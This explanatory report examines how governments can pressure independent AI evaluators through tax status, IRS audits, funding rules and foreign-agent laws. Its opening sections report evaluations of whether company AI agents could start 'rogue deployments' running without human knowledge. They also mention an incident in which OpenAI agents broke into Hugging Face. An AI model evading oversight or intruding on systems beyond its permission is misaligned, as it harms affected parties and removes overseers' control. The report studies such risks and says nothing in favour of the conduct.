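# Government leverage over independent AI evaluators and safety nonprofits

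## What independent AI evaluators do and what they need from governments

Independent AI evaluators are outside organisations that test AI companies' models and the safety measures around them. In a typical test, they check whether AI agents (programs that carry out tasks on a computer by themselves) could start running without their developer's knowledge, or whether the developer's monitoring would catch them if they tried. Evaluators need AI companies to give them access. They also depend on governments for tax exemption, permission to take money from abroad and, increasingly, official acceptance as evaluators. A government that dislikes their work can use that dependence against them.

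A third-party evaluator is an organisation outside an AI company that tests the company's models or safety measures and reports what it finds. A watchdog monitors and criticises AI companies or governments, but nobody hires it to test models. Independence means that no developer, funder or government can change which tests an organisation chooses, what it finds or what it publishes. Demand for evaluators rose sharply in September 2026, when heads of AI companies called for outside testers to work inside their firms and six companies signed the White House accord, a set of voluntary commitments that include hiring external auditors.

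### The kinds of organisation

The best-known evaluators are nonprofits. METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research) studies whether the developers of the most advanced AI agents are on track to lose control of them, and has piloted risk assessments with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon. Redwood Research became more widely known after a swarm of OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a site where developers share models, in July 2026. *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom* (Smith, 2026) reported that OpenAI brought in Redwood as one of two main outside investigators. METR also investigated the breach. Transluce, another nonprofit, founded and chairs the AI Evaluator Forum, a network of evaluators. In December 2025, the Forum issued AEF-1, a standard and checklist for outside evaluations, which Transluce lists on its *Governance* page.

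Commercial assessors do similar work for fees. *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (Curi, 2026) reports that Booz Allen, a defence and technology contractor, evaluates AI systems for clients. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) names the consulting firm Accenture among the company's evaluators. A large firm can stay in business after losing one evaluation client, while most charities could not survive losing their main donor. But a defence contractor has a lot of other government business to protect.

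Policy nonprofits and watchdogs, such as the Center for Democracy & Technology and SaferAI, work mainly on rules and public criticism. SaferAI's director, Henry Papadatos, told Curi that the companies' voluntary disclosures are good but that relying on goodwill is not enough. Watchdogs can publish such criticism without any company's permission or access, but they still need a legal form, a bank account and donors.

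Governments also test models themselves. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (2026), which began in 2024 as a network of AI safety institutes, has ten members: Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States. The Commerce Department runs the American testing centre, first called the AI Safety Institute and later the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) considers the science too young for any outside test to certify a model as safe, but calls such tests a critical part of encouraging companies to do better. These government bodies can work with independent evaluators, buy their services, fund them and compete with them, sometimes all at the same time.

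### One evaluation, from access to publication

In early 2026, METR ran an exercise with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI and disclosed the terms in unusual detail. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* examined whether agents used inside the four companies could start a "rogue deployment", a set of agents running without human knowledge or permission. METR concluded that the agents plausibly could start small rogue deployments but could not make them highly robust against countermeasures.

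Independent evaluators first need money and staff. Elizabeth Barnes, METR's founder, wrote in an earlier appeal to donors that METR competes with the AI companies themselves for researchers, so fundraising limits hiring. A funder can stop an evaluation by not renewing a grant, and a government can stop one by revoking the tax status that makes grants possible, blocking money from abroad, or refusing a researcher a visa.

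Next, the evaluator and the company agree on access. Each of the four companies voluntarily gave METR access to its most capable internal model, including the raw text the model produces while reasoning, along with private information about how staff used and monitored AI. METR also let any company withdraw silently, for any reason, until it had approved the release of its private information. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, says flatly that it is not, partly because Anthropic can revoke whatever authority METR has there. A government can influence this step by letting the company know which evaluators it would prefer the company to hire.

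The access a developer grants limits what evaluators can find. Until recently, outsiders often tested only the final version of a model, shortly before release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) points out that such tests could not have caught the Hugging Face breach, which arose much earlier in development. Deeper access exposes evaluators to more confidential information. METR (2026) sorts information into six levels of confidentiality and restricts details of unreleased models to the researchers directly involved, who use codenames. A government demand for an evaluator's records would conflict with these confidentiality commitments, and companies might share less afterwards.

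METR then wrote a private report for each company, and the companies decided which non-public facts could be published. METR flagged a redaction only where it judged the missing material highly relevant to its conclusions. Later agreements have tightened the rules on disclosure, but companies still have power over the evidence. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) freely states its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it wanted to withhold information that could speed up other developers. Apollo's agreement with OpenAI, quoted in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026), lets OpenAI request redactions of confidential material, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo may not publish what employees say in discussions unless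 OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to attest, Apollo can tell readers so.

The four companies had no veto over publication. METR sent them a courtesy draft a week ahead and made minor edits in response. *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026) reported that Anthropic also cannot block the conclusions of the six METR staff who have worked inside the company since October 2026, though *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (EconoTimes, 2026) adds that it can still require some redactions. METR has used this freedom. METR (2026) judged that an Anthropic risk report of February 2026 did not adequately support its own conclusion. In November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from the company's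 July models was low, but held that the models had plausibly crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

METR has also acknowledged that softer pressure affects its work. In the four-company exercise, it set a fairly high bar for contesting redactions and sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor very relevant, because its work depends on good relations with the companies. A donor who dislikes a report can apply the same pressure by hinting that it may withhold the next grant, and a government can do so by hinting that it may withhold a contract or open an inquiry.

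A developer can change what a particular report contains. Governments rarely control the draft unless they paid for the work under a contract that covers publication, but they can damage the organisation that would write future reports.

### Two kinds of independence

Most of the debate about evaluators' independence concerns independence from developers. Anthropic asks that evaluators hold no equity in the company they assess and not depend on it financially or operationally. The AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter with more than a hundred signatories, asks for full editorial control, no payment that depends on findings, redactions limited in time and purpose, and protection from retaliatory lawsuits. Its five conditions guard only against the company under evaluation, so an evaluator could meet all five and still lose its tax exemption,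 foreign donors or federal contract because of government action.

An evaluator that protects its findings from AI companies by refusing their money can become more dependent on institutions that a government controls or regulates, as METR has. METR has accepted no funding from AI companies, and its *Why donate?* page also rules out gifts made by, or at the direction of, employees of frontier AI companies. That is stricter than the older policy Barnes described, under which METR would consider gifts from company staff below the senior ranks so long as they made up less than half its funding. METR relies instead on foundations, individuals and pooled funds, along with some public money. Britain's AI Security Institute is among its funders, and a small part of its income comes from a contract with the European AI Office. Donors' gifts are subject to tax and charity law, while the public money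 comes directly from governments.

An evaluator that relied on fees from developers could withstand the loss of a grant or even of its charitable status, but it would depend on the companies it tests for its income. A proposal in Tech Policy Press offers a compromise in which the leading AI companies would pay into a common assessment fund. The Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI companies, would set it up. Pooling the money would reduce any single company's influence over evaluators, but the industry would still be funding them, and a government with influence over the industry would have influence over the fund.

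Even without fees, METR is not fully separate from developers, because it uses large amounts of free model access from them. In *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation*, Bak-Coleman (2026) doubts that placing a charity between investors and evaluators reduces investors' influence at all, because the same billionaires invest in AI companies and fund the charities, and staff move among the companies, charities and evaluators. In *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, Bak-Coleman (2026) finds gaps in the AEF-1 checklist. For example, it covers evaluation staff who work for the developer at the same time, but not those discussing a job there, as one of METR's evaluators at Anthropic was. The objection is a valid point about public trust, though METR disclosed the talks and has published findings Anthropic would not have chosen. Officials who want to discredit an evaluator can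 also cite these facts, which makes evaluators more exposed to governments.

### Who pays

Coefficient Giving, a grantmaker formerly called Open Philanthropy, funds a large part of the field. It directed over $1 billion to all its causes in 2025 (Berger, 2026, *2025 Letter from the CEO*). It helped start Redwood Research and still funds it, with a grant that Stan (2026), in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*, puts at $36 million. Epoch AI, a nonprofit that measures AI progress, lists $22.7 million from Coefficient in October 2026 alone on its *Funders* page. Coefficient is also a main supporter of FAR.AI, a safety research group that drew over $30 million in commitments in 2025 (*FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support*, 2026). METR's donors are more varied. An official inquiry into Coefficient could harm the groups that rely on it as much as an inquiry into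 each of them would.

Much more money may be coming. Coefficient's chief executive, Alexander Berger, projects that new wealth from AI company shares will add roughly $40 billion a year to American philanthropy if Anthropic and OpenAI both go public. Anthropic has since done so. Americans gave a record $617.2 billion to all causes in 2025, according to Fortune (2026), so the addition would be about 6.5 per cent. Only a fraction would go to AI safety, and METR's rule bars gifts from the employees who hold many of the shares.

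This income would rise and fall with the industry the evaluators examine. Coefficient itself holds AI investments and has promised future equity from them to a malaria charity (Against Malaria Foundation, *Coefficient Giving commits future equity from its AI and biosecurity investments*, 2026). In *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking*, Chen (2026) asks what would happen to safety funding if the leading companies lost 80 per cent of their value within two years, and suspects that several major donors are heavily exposed. After such a fall, evaluators would find public money more attractive, whatever its conditions.

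### What a government can withhold or impose

Governments hold five things that evaluators and watchdogs need.

- **Legal and tax status.** Many American groups have 501(c)(3) status, the US tax status of charities: the organisation pays no income tax on its charitable work, and donors may deduct their gifts. The Internal Revenue Service (IRS), the US tax agency, grants and revokes it. Some grantmakers fund only or mainly organisations that have it, so revocation can cost far more than the tax.
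- **Permission to receive money.** Some countries require a funding permit before a group may take money from abroad. Others have a foreign-agent law, which makes groups register or carry a label because of foreign money or influence.
- **Public funds.** Grants and contracts come with conditions, and officials can decline to renew them or cancel them.
- **Freedom from investigation.** An inquiry takes up staff time and legal fees, and can frighten donors, before it has found anything.
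- **Recognition or access.** Officials can decide whose evaluations count towards a government scheme, and can encourage companies to admit one evaluator and exclude another.

Each of these powers has ordinary uses, but officials are retaliating when they use one because of what an organisation said or found, whatever legal ground they cite.

How much a government power can harm an evaluator depends on the evaluator's budget. The example evaluator, an invented US charity, spends $20 million a year and holds $8 million in reserves. If all income stopped, the reserves would pay for just under five months of work. The table shows how long they would cover the loss of a single income source if spending stayed the same.

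| Source of income | Amount a year | Share | Reserves would fill the gap for | Most direct government lever |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US foundations | $13 million | 65% | about 7 months | tax status |
| British donors | $3 million | 15% | 32 months | rules on foreign money |
| US federal contracts | $2 million | 10% | 48 months | cancellation or non-renewal |
| Commercial clients | $2 million | 10% | 48 months | recognition of evaluators |

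Federal contracts are the easiest income for a hostile administration to cut off, but the example evaluator could operate without them for years. Its foundation grants are harder to cut off, because the government would have to act against the evaluator's tax status as a charity or against the foundations themselves. Without those grants, the evaluator would have to cut staff or close within the year.

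## Tax exemption: how it is granted, examined and revoked

The example evaluator receives $13 million a year from American foundations, and this funding depends largely on its 501(c)(3) status. Before the IRS can revoke that status, it must examine the organisation, propose revocation in writing and allow an appeal. A federal court can then overturn the decision. These steps often take years, but donors can leave as soon as they hear of an audit, so the process protects a charity's legal status better than its income.

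### Qualifying for exemption

The Code of Federal Regulations' *Organizations organized and operated for religious, charitable, scientific, testing for public safety* (2019) sets two tests. The organisational test requires a charity's founding documents to limit it to exempt purposes, such as scientific or educational work. The operational test requires the charity to pursue those purposes and not enrich the people who run it.

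AI evaluators do better to seek exemption as scientific or educational organisations than for "testing for public safety", though that exempt purpose also seems to fit them. Donors cannot deduct gifts to an organisation that qualifies only for public safety testing. Tax regulations exclude ordinary commercial product testing from scientific research, so an evaluator that ran routine checks for paying developers and kept the results private would have a weaker claim to scientific status than one that published its methods and findings. The example evaluator earns a tenth of its income from commercial clients, which is unlikely to endanger its exemption, though it could owe tax on any profit from that work.

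A 501(c)(3) organisation may not campaign for or against candidates. It may lobby, which means trying to influence specific legislation, but only within limits. A report that finds a model dangerous is not lobbying, and neither is a balanced analysis of a bill, as long as the analysis does not urge readers to contact legislators.

Unless a charity chooses the alternative limit, lobbying may not be a "substantial part" of its work. The IRS judges this from all the circumstances, including the time and money spent, which gives officials wide discretion. In 1966, during the Johnson administration, the Sierra Club ran newspaper advertisements against dams in the Grand Canyon. The next day, the IRS warned the club that gifts to it might no longer be deductible, and it later revoked the club's charitable status for substantial lobbying.

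Since 1976, most charities have been able to choose a limit on lobbying spending instead of the vaguer general rule. The limit is capped at $1 million a year, according to the IRS's *Measuring lobbying activity*. Below that cap, a charity may spend on lobbying 20 per cent of its first $500,000 of exempt-purpose spending, 15 per cent of the second, 10 per cent of the third and 5 per cent of the rest, according to Tax Notes. The formula would allow the example evaluator, which spends $20 million, $1.15 million for lobbying, so the $1 million cap applies. It may spend no more than $250,000 of that on urging the public to contact legislators. A research group that chooses this limit can show an auditor that it stayed below a fixed figure, so it has little reason to stay under the vaguer rule.

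To obtain 501(c)(3) status, an organisation files an application describing its planned activities, finances and leaders. If the IRS approves the application, it sends a determination letter, which donors can rely on. An applicant that has taken the required steps but has received no decision after 270 days can go to court. The IRS can compare the description in the application with what the organisation actually does, even years later.

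### Selection and examination

The IRS finds candidates for audit through complaints, press reports, referrals from other agencies and data analysis of charities' annual returns (Form 990), according to the International Center for Not-for-Profit Law's *IRS Investigations of Nonprofits* (2026). The agency also sets priorities each year. Among those for fiscal 2026, EY (2026) singled out arrangements for paying college athletes for the use of their names and images.

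Anyone can complain to the IRS, so political opponents can start the ordinary process. The IRS opened an online tool for tips in February 2026 and can pay informants 15 to 30 per cent of what it collects through their information. Members of Congress also name targets. In September 2026, the House Ways and Means Committee urged the IRS to revoke the tax exemption of the Middle East Children's Alliance over alleged ties to a terrorist organisation (Mizell, 2026, *House Republicans press IRS to strip Middle East Children's Alliance*). Other requests have concerned groups that oppose data centres.

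In a compliance check, the mildest form of scrutiny, the IRS reviews filed forms and asks questions. A charity can decline, but the IRS may then open an audit if it has concerns. In an audit, agents can demand books and records, interview staff and summon third parties such as banks. CPA Practice Advisor's *Tax-Exempt Organizations and the IRS* lists board minutes, publications, contracts, ledgers and bank statements among the usual requests.

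An IRS request for records could cover an AI evaluator's contracts with developers, and a private confidentiality agreement would not by itself defeat an IRS summons. If the evaluator refused to comply, the IRS would have to ask a court to enforce the summons. The court would check that the investigation had a legitimate purpose, that the material was relevant and not already in the agency's possession, and that the IRS had followed its own procedure. ICNL notes that such challenges have been rare. An evaluator can reduce the risk of exposing developers' technical secrets by keeping them out of its financial and board records.

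An audit can end with no change, required corrections or, less often, a negotiated agreement. The IRS can also propose to revoke the exemption or to reclassify a public charity as a private foundation. Many evaluators depend on a few large donors, which can put them at risk of reclassification because public charities normally have to show broad public support. A reclassified evaluator would stay exempt but would pay tax on investment income and follow stricter operating rules.

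### Revocation, appeal and court review

If the IRS proposes revocation, the charity generally has 30 days to file a written protest. The case then goes to the IRS Independent Office of Appeals, which can settle it after weighing the chance that the government would lose in court. The charity remains exempt until the IRS issues a final adverse letter.

Independent Sector (2026) reported that the Senate Finance Committee approved a bipartisan amendment in July 2026 that would explicitly include exemption decisions among those taxpayers may appeal. Nonprofit Brief's *How the IRS Actually Revokes Tax-Exempt Status* (2026) reports that two House Democrats introduced the PROOF Act in September to write more of the examination procedure into statute. Both proposals would make it harder for an administration to weaken protections that now rest partly on IRS practice.

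In 1974, the Supreme Court held that Bob Jones University, a Christian university in South Carolina, could not sue before any tax was due to stop the IRS from revoking its exemption. *Contesting Adverse IRS Determinations Through Declaratory Judgment Actions* describes the ruling as giving the IRS absolute discretion to strip a charity of its status. Congress responded in 1976 with section 7428 of the Internal Revenue Code, which gave charities the right to challenge a revocation in court.

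Under section 7428, a charity that has used up its appeals within the IRS has 90 days from the mailing of the final letter to ask a court to declare that it still qualifies. It can choose the Tax Court, the Court of Federal Claims or the federal district court in Washington. These courts differ in the evidence they will consider, according to *The High Stakes of Section 501(c)(3) Tax-Exempt Status Revocation* (Blum, Rizek and Dawson, 2025). The Tax Court can hear new evidence about a revocation, while the Court of Federal Claims requires a motion to add to the IRS's record, and the Washington court has no rule expressly allowing additions. A charity that suspects a political motive will usually want the court that can consider the most evidence from outside the IRS's record.

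Section 7428 also protects some gifts while the case is pending, even if the charity eventually loses. An individual can still deduct up to $1,000 in total, and gifts from other charities have no such limit. However, this protection covers only the deduction rules. A private foundation must also satisfy separate rules on its grants, so its lawyers may still advise it to stop giving or take extra precautions.

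The date a revocation takes effect can matter as much as the decision to revoke. According to Protect Democracy's *What if … your organization is concerned about an IRS investigation?* (2026), it is generally the date of the final determination. But the IRS can backdate the revocation to earlier years if a charity misstated important facts or came to operate very differently from what it had told the agency. When the IRS revoked Bob Jones University's exemption in 1976, it made the revocation effective from 1970.

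The government can suspend a group's exemption much faster by designating it as terrorist or as supporting terrorism. Under Section 501(p), the suspension is then automatic, with no IRS audit and no appeal through the tax system. The organisation's only recourse is to challenge the designation itself in federal court.

### Barriers to political interference

Section 7217 of the Internal Revenue Code, enacted in 1998, makes it a crime for the president, the vice president, their staffs and most cabinet members to ask the IRS, directly or indirectly, to start or stop an audit of a particular taxpayer. An IRS employee who receives such a request must report it to the Treasury's inspector general for tax administration. Breaking either rule can bring five years in prison and a $5,000 fine.

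The law does not cover the attorney general, members of Congress or lower-ranking Treasury appointees, though a request that an appointee passed on for the Treasury secretary could still be an indirect request by the secretary. It bans requests about a "particular taxpayer", so a president can order scrutiny of a whole category of organisations. The secretary can also make written requests that follow from a change in tax policy. Any prosecution would have to come from the Justice Department, which is part of the same administration.

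Section 6103 makes tax returns and audit files confidential, including the fact that an audit exists. Unauthorised disclosure by a federal employee is a felony. Treasury staff may see a charity's file only if their tax duties require it. But the chairs of the congressional tax committees can obtain returns, and their committees can vote to publish them.

Secrecy protects a charity's reputation during an audit, but it prevents the IRS from telling the public whether a reported crackdown has begun. The IRS has not always maintained that secrecy. It wrongly released the donor list of the National Organization for Marriage, a conservative group, and opponents published the list in 2012. The government paid $50,000 to settle the case in 2014.

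### Bob Jones University and "public policy"

The most important court decision on revocation is *Bob Jones University v. United States* (1983). The university banned interracial dating. In 1970, the IRS announced that it would no longer exempt private schools that discriminated by race, and it applied the policy to Bob Jones under presidents of both parties. After the IRS revoked its exemption, the university paid $21 in unemployment tax for one employee and sued for a refund, which allowed it to contest the revocation in court.

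The Reagan administration stopped defending the IRS's position in 1982, so the Supreme Court appointed an outside lawyer to argue for it. The Court upheld the revocation 8–1. It reasoned that a charity must serve a public purpose and may not violate fundamental public policy, even if its work otherwise fits the statute.

That reasoning could be dangerous for a charity whose work conflicts with an administration's programme. But the Court limited it to cases where there could be no doubt about the policy, and it relied on decades of action by Congress, the courts and presidents against racial segregation. Justice Powell, who agreed with the result, warned against treating exemption as a reward for supporting government views. A president's wish to build AI quickly falls far short of this standard, so an evaluator that recommended slower deployment would have a strong defence.

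The IRS has used the doctrine almost exclusively against racial discrimination in education. In September 2026, the Treasury and the IRS (2026) proposed to extend it to private schools that use race-based preferences, which the administration considers discriminatory even when schools describe them as inclusive. The proposal is still limited to race and education, but it shows how an administration can change the rule for a whole class of charities at once. Charities can comment on a proposed regulation and challenge the final version in court, which is easier than proving political bias in a single audit.

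### The delayed applications exposed in 2013

The IRS can also put pressure on groups while they are applying for an exemption. From 2010, staff in its Cincinnati office set aside applications for extra review if they contained terms associated with conservative groups, such as "Tea Party", "Patriots" or "9/12". Many of the applicants sought section 501(c)(4) status, which covers social-welfare organisations and allows some campaigning.

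In May 2013, the Treasury's inspector general for tax administration reported that the inappropriate criteria had stayed in place for more than 18 months. By December 2012, of the 296 applications the inspector general reviewed, the IRS had approved 108 and denied none, applicants had withdrawn 28, and the other 160 had been open for 206 to 1,138 days. The IRS had also sent unnecessary questions to 98 groups, in some cases asking for donors' names.

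The Obama administration's Justice Department closed its criminal investigation in 2015 without charges, after finding poor management but no criminal intent. In 2017, the inspector general reported that the IRS had also singled out applications with left-leaning markers, including "Progressive", "Occupy" and links to ACORN, a defunct community organising network. This weakens the claim that the agency set out to harm only conservative groups, but it does not excuse filtering applications by political names, and conservative groups did face long delays.

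The IRS apologised to one set of conservative plaintiffs in October 2017. In a separate class action, the government agreed to pay $3.5 million to 428 groups, about $8,200 each before legal costs. The money came more than four years after the affair became public, too late to help a new organisation that had needed its exemption to get its first grant.

### Harvard, H.R. 9495 and the Treasury "blueprint"

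In the spring of 2025, President Trump suggested that Harvard should lose its tax exemption because it promoted political and ideological views, and he later announced that the government would take the exemption away. The law is unsettled on whether public posts like these count as indirect requests under section 7217. Frank Bisignano, the IRS's chief executive, testified in 2026 that the agency had "never" acted on the president's statements about political opponents.

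Congress has considered a faster way to revoke exemptions. H.R. 9495 would have let the Treasury secretary designate a charity as a "terrorist supporting organization" for giving material support to a listed terrorist group within the previous three years. The charity would have had 90 days to respond before losing its exemption, and the secretary could have withheld evidence on national security grounds. The charity could have appealed and gone to court, but it would have had the burden of contesting a designation already made.

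The House passed the bill in November 2024 by 219 votes to 184, but it stalled in the Senate. House Republicans put similar language into their 2025 tax bill and removed it before the vote. By January 2026, a new version, H.R. 6800, was with the Ways and Means Committee, according to The NonProfit Times' *Threats And Bluster*. Most AI evaluators have no plausible link to a terrorist group, so the bill would matter more to large foundations with grantees in many countries. If one of these foundations lost its tax-exempt status, the evaluators it funds could lose that funding.

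In August 2026, a New York Post article, *Trump admin set to target George Soros nonprofit, Southern Poverty Law Center* (Franey, 2026), suggested that the Treasury might act without a new law. It cited unnamed sources who said that aides to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent were drafting a "blueprint" for stripping left-leaning groups of their tax exemption. The groups included two civil rights organisations, the Council on American-Islamic Relations and the Southern Poverty Law Center, and the Open Society Foundations, the financier George Soros's grantmaking network. The plan drew partly on a 2025 presidential memorandum about political violence.

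Senators Ron Wyden and Raphael Warnock replied in a letter of 2 September, which the Senate Finance Committee (2026) published. They asked for the blueprint, the names of the officials who had recommended targets and any instructions to finish before the November elections. They warned that political officials might have broken section 7217 by influencing audits, or section 6103 by looking at taxpayers' files. A day earlier, Doggett and Sewell (2026), two House Democrats, had complained that the IRS had answered none of the sixteen questions about political targeting they had sent in April. They also reminded Bisignano of a "100 percent" commitment to an IRS free of such targeting, and quoted a critic from outside their party, Walter Olson of the libertarian Cato Institute, who objected to revoking exemptions along ideological lines.

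The administration describes its efforts as protection against fraud and extremism. Ken Kies, the acting IRS chief counsel, told Fox News that "Tax-exempt status is not immunity from scrutiny." The U.S. Treasury has proposed changing Form 990 to show more about government grants and fiscal sponsorship, in which one charity houses another group's project. These are legitimate subjects for a tax authority. But they do not explain why officials would choose targets by their politics or work towards an election deadline, if the New York Post's sources were right.

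By early December 2026, no revocation of the tax exemptions of Harvard or the three organisations named in the report had become public. The IRS may still have opened audits, which it cannot lawfully announce. The clearest evidence of action is an IRS memo, obtained by The New York Times, that listed at least four criminal investigations in the administration's crackdown on left-wing groups, according to Political Wire's *IRS Opens Criminal Probes Into Left-Wing Groups* (2026). The pages that reporters saw did not name the targets, and Walker's *The IRS Has Launched at Least 4 Criminal Probes Into Left-Wing Groups* (2026) adds that they gave no reasons for the inquiries. A criminal inquiry can be worse for a charity than a slow revocation, because agents can arrive unannounced and individual staff may face charges.

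### Canada's audits of political activity

Canada ran a more systematic programme of auditing charities. In January 2012, its natural resources minister accused "environmental and other radical groups" of trying to block major projects. That March, the Conservative government's budget gave the Canada Revenue Agency C$8 million, later raised to C$13.4 million, to examine charities' political activities. At the time, charities could devote about 10 per cent of their resources to nonpartisan political work. The agency planned 60 audits and began with environmental groups.

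A Liberal government took office in 2015 and began to wind the programme down. By January 2016, the agency had completed 30 audits, five of which had led to revocation, mainly for reasons other than politics. So the programme found little of the misconduct that had justified it, although every audited charity had to spend time and money defending itself.

Canada Without Poverty, a small anti-poverty charity, challenged the legal limit on charities' political activity after auditors decided that nearly all its work was political. In July 2018, an Ontario court ruled that the limit violated the charity's freedom of expression, because it could not pursue its charitable purpose without speaking about policy. Parliament removed the limit on nonpartisan policy work that December but kept the ban on partisan activity.

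American charities cannot expect the same result. In *Regan v. Taxation With Representation*, decided the day before *Bob Jones*, the US Supreme Court unanimously upheld the limit on lobbying by 501(c)(3) organisations. It held that Congress does not have to subsidise lobbying, but may not use tax benefits to suppress particular ideas. An American evaluator therefore has a better case against selective enforcement than against the lobbying limit.

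### What revocation would cost the example evaluator

The tax bill alone would probably be small for the example evaluator, which spends everything it receives. A taxable corporation pays 21 per cent on its profit, so a $1 million surplus would lead to a bill of about $210,000. Among the organisations named in the blueprint report, Franey reported that the Southern Poverty Law Center would have owed roughly $354,000 for 2024, compared with $163.6 million for the Soros network, which has large investments.

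A backdated revocation could cost more. If the evaluator had built its whole $8 million reserve during the reopened years, and the IRS treated all of it as taxable profit, the evaluator would owe $1.68 million in tax, plus interest and penalties. This is close to a worst case, since the evaluator could argue that much of the money came from gifts, which are not taxed.

Individual donors would lose their deductions, which can save a wealthy American up to about 35 cents per dollar given. The example evaluator's budget includes no such donors, but it would find them harder to recruit as replacements. Its foundations could still give, but private foundations would have to exercise "expenditure responsibility". Before making a grant, they would have to investigate the evaluator and sign a detailed agreement with it. They would then have to collect reports on how it spent the money and report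 to the IRS themselves. A foundation that skipped these steps would owe a tax of 20 per cent of the grant, or $2.6 million on the full $13 million.

Large foundations know how to do this, because they use the same procedure for some other grants. Smaller ones, and funds whose rules allow grants only to charities, might stop giving. If the evaluator relied on being a nonprofit research organisation to get work visas outside the annual H-1B cap, it could also lose that access.

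Legal fees depend on how far the dispute goes, and are assumed here to be $1.5 million for an audit, an appeal and a trial. The table shows how long the evaluator's remaining reserves would cover different losses of foundation money if it kept spending $20 million a year.

| Foundation money lost | Annual gap | Reserves last, after legal fees | Reserves last, after legal fees and $1.68 million in back tax |
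|---|---|---|---|
| One quarter | $3.25 million | 24 months | about 18 months |
| Half | $6.5 million | 12 months | about 9 months |
| All | $13 million | 6 months | about 4 months |

Losing donors would harm an evaluator far more than the tax, and the losses could begin years before a final decision because section 7428 does not require foundations to renew grants during an audit. The evaluator could win in court after dismissing most of its researchers. Written commitments from its main funders to keep giving during a dispute would therefore help it more than a larger legal budget.

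### Early signs of a politically driven audit

An audit letter by itself is weak evidence of political pressure. NonProfit PRO's *IRS Nonprofit Audits Are Surging* reports that audits of exempt organisations rose by about a third in fiscal 2025, even though the IRS has lost more than 30 per cent of its revenue agents, according to Brookings' *Compliance and enforcement*. The IRS may audit an evaluator just because it has late filings, an unusual pay package or a large commercial income.

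A stronger sign of political motive is that officials or their allies named the organisation before the IRS contacted it, especially if it had recently published an unwelcome report. Leaked details of an audit are more serious still, because only someone with access to the file should have them. Ordinary auditors ask about spending, pay, lobbying and records. Requests for staff members' political views, or for donors' names with no connection to a tax issue, would be another sign, and would resemble the improper questions the IRS asked from 2010 to 2012.

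Civil IRS auditors normally write first and arrange visits, while criminal investigators can turn up without notice. Bloomberg Government's *IRS Vow to Amp Up Audits Puts Tax-Exempt Entities in Crosshairs* (2025) described a perceived shift towards using criminal investigations as the main method. IRS guidance tells civil staff not to reveal a simultaneous criminal inquiry, so an audit letter does not rule one out. A charity should consult a tax lawyer before its staff answer questions from either.

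It is difficult to prove that the IRS targeted a charity for an improper reason, such as punishing protected speech. To win a claim of selective enforcement, the charity generally has to show both that motive and that the IRS treated it differently from similar organisations. Different treatment is hard to show because audits are confidential, so the charity cannot see who else the IRS has audited. A charity that only wants to question officials about a summons has a somewhat easier task, because it needs only specific facts that plausibly suggest bad faith. A dated record of public threats, official contacts and unusual requests, started before any audit begins, could supply those facts.

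## Foreign-agent registers and foreign-funding permits outside the United States

No American official has to approve in advance the $3 million a year that the example evaluator receives from its British donors. Many other governments control such gifts through foreign-agent registers or funding permits. Courts have ruled against several of these laws, but often only after years of litigation, and Russia ignored the rulings against it.

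A group on a foreign-agent register can usually keep receiving foreign money, but it must label its publications, file extra reports and pay fines for mistakes. Where foreign funding requires a permit, a group without one cannot lawfully accept the money, however open it is about its donors. Registration tends to weaken a group gradually, through cost and lost trust, while losing a permit can stop its work within weeks.

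### Russia's register

Russia's Foreign Agents Act of July 2012 covered nonprofits that received foreign money and engaged in "political activity", which meant trying to influence state decisions and public opinion. According to the European Court of Human Rights' leading judgment on the law, *Ecodefence and Others v. Russia* (2022), a registered group had to mark everything it published as the work of a foreign agent, account separately for foreign money, pay for a yearly audit and report to the Ministry of Justice up to four times a year instead of once. Failing to register or to label a publication could bring a fine of 300,000 to 500,000 roubles, then about €7,500 to €12,500. Anyone who deliberately avoided registration risked two years in prison, later raised to five.

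The Russian government argued that the law made foreign-funded politics transparent and did not stop anyone from taking money or speaking. It also maintained that "foreign agent" had no negative undertones. In a large December 2016 survey, 60 per cent of Russians had negative associations with the term and 3 per cent positive ones.

At first, groups were supposed to register themselves. In June 2014, parliament allowed the ministry to add them without their consent. In 2016, it redefined "political activity" to include publishing opinion polls, conducting sociological research and spreading views on government policy. Further amendments barred registered groups from monitoring elections, nominating prison monitors and reviewing draft laws for corruption risks. Parliament also extended the label to media outlets and then to individuals.

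Since 1 December 2022, Russia has been able to label someone a foreign agent without finding any foreign money. *“Foreign agent media” list expanded* (Richter, 2022) explains that a vaguely defined "foreign influence" is enough. An analysis published by the Wilson Center, a Washington research institute, points out that Russia can now label a person "an agent of nobody". The law, in ICNL's translation, *On Control over Activities of Persons Under Foreign Influence* (2022), defines influence to include "coercion, persuasion and/or other means". Foreign sources include every foreign citizen and anyone under a foreign citizen's influence.

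The 2022 law still exempts science from "political activity", provided the work does not contradict Russia's national interests. But the exemption does not cover publishing material for an unlimited audience, which is a separate ground for designation. A laboratory that posted a technical report on its website could therefore become a foreign agent if officials decided that a foreign colleague had influenced it.

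Designation as a foreign agent now excludes a group from most official work. According to ICNL's translation, a designated group cannot join government expert panels, bid for public contracts, receive state money or help secure critical information infrastructure. An AI evaluator designated under these rules could not advise the government or test its systems. The ministry can also prohibit a group's planned programme, and a court can dissolve the group if it carries out the programme anyway.

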